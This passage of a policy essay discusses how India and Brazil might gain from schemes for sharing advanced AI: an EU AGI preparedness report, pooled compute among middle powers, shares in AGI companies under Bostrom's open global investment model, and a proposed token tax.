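### A plan for Europe

Negele and colleagues, writing for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, want the president of the European Commission to order an "AGI Preparedness Report". A prominent political figure with technical credibility would lead the work and ideally finish it within six months. Their model is the influential report on European competitiveness that Mario Draghi led.

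The report would sort uses of AI by how much control Europe needs. Armies and power grids might need systems under full European control, while a tourist office could buy an ordinary commercial service. It would also ask whether Europe should build frontier models, how it could respond to a cut in chip supplies, and how to make decisions faster in a crisis. Starting with a report seems slow for a technology that may be only a few years away, but the 27 member states could waste a lot of money if each prepared for a different future.

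The proposal includes India among several "AI bridge powers", along with Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, which have strong technical abilities but no independent access to frontier development. Europe might share compute with them, bargain with suppliers together or run joint research projects. India could gain partners that depend less on Washington's goodwill, though Negele and colleagues raise these ideas only as questions.

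Brazil isn't on the list and would gain less, but it might be able to bargain through trade. The EU's revised agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur lets Europe suspend benefits over serious breaches of climate commitments. Brazil could ask for terms of its own in later deals, such as time on European computers.

### Joint projects of middle powers

Countries could also pool their money and build models together. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Behind AI a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics*, Lehdonvirta writes that Britain could either join countries such as France and Germany to reach the size needed for a publicly owned cloud, or keep using American hyperscalers and manage that dependence politically. The Arab News opinion article *How developing countries can make the most of AI* calls for similar cooperation among developing countries, since none can afford the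 investment alone.

All countries outside the United States and China together have roughly 10% of the world's AI compute, about as much as OpenAI used at the end of 2025, so the total amount is not the main obstacle. They couldn't pool all of it, because American companies own many of the chips and other customers need them. A project using a tenth of it would have about one-eleventh of OpenAI's compute and, by the formula, would lag a little over a year behind. The members would also have to keep increasing their spending as fast as OpenAI does, which voters may not accept.

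India's and Brazil's influence would depend heavily on the voting rules. Both are associate members of CERN, which such proposals often take as their model. They pay contributions and their companies can bid for contracts, but they have no vote in its council. A similar arrangement for AI would give their researchers computing power and experience but no say over what the project trains or releases. India could reasonably ask for more say, since it would bring engineers, language data and users. Brazil could offer clean power for the data centres, though it would still need American licences for the chips.

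### Shares in an AGI company

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate these companies but promise not to seize them or impose punitive taxes. Other governments could influence the companies as shareholders, as regulators of their own markets and through diplomacy.

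The companies could also spread their data centres across several countries. If the American government broke its promises, a host government could seize the data centres on its territory as a last resort. This partly supports the jurisdiction argument, because the threat of seizure would protect an agreement that both sides want to keep. India might gain more from hosting a data centre under such an agreement than from trying to regulate the training runs inside it.

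Bostrom compares the plan with an AGI project owned by the US government, using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Worldwide share ownership scores about 0.90–0.92. A US government project would score 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, because 95.8% of the world's people would have none.

If countries bought shares in proportion to their income, India would own about 3% of the company, Brazil 2% and the United States 26%. India and Brazil would get more than they would from an American state project, but very little per person. If the company were worth $1 trillion, a 1% stake would cost $10 billion, about nine times the IndiaAI Mission's whole budget.

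Votes could be even more unequal. In Bostrom's example, shares carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, and any one country's holding might be capped at 20%. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and the founders hold one with 1,000 votes while the other 99 have one vote each. A country that bought 20 of the one-vote shares would get a fifth of the profits but less than 2% of the votes. Bostrom suggests that countries could earn the right to buy shares with more votes by joining an agreement on responsible AI. India and Brazil would therefore need good terms on voting rights as well as money.

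The plan requires less change than the others. Alphabet and Meta already sell shares to the public, although a few people control them, and Anthropic has filed for a share sale. But sharing profits more widely doesn't by itself make a company more careful, and investors in Mumbai may want a quick return as much as investors in New York do.

### Taxes on AI use

Countries that never own part of an AI company could still tax its sales. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose research on a "token tax", a surcharge on the tokens a model processes for its final users. If a customer's tokens cost $1 and the rate is 10%, the AI company pays the government 10 cents. The country where the customer uses the model would collect the money, so countries without data centres could benefit.

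The company that runs the chips would check the bills, first by comparing the reported number of tokens with what it can observe from outside. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate for that type of model, and finally it would inspect the model's internal records. A model run on someone's own computer would escape these checks, a problem that Irwin and colleagues leave for further research. They also want rates to vary by language, because the same text can take more tokens in one language than in another.

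If ten million Indians paid 399 rupees a month for a chatbot, a 10% Indian tax on those subscriptions would raise about 4.8 billion rupees a year, close to half of what the government set aside for the IndiaAI Mission in 2026–27. Brazil has fewer users but higher incomes, so it might raise less in total but more per subscriber. Both countries could spend the money on local models, testing or help for people who lose their jobs.

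The gain is smaller than it looks because India already charges 18% goods and services tax on digital subscriptions, including foreign ones. A higher rate would also discourage people from using AI, and the case for adoption depends on that use. Irwin and colleagues consider the objection that AI superpowers could veto such taxes. India's experience supports this objection, since it scrapped a 2% tax on foreign online sellers in 2024 and a 6% tax on online advertising in 2025 after years of American opposition to both.
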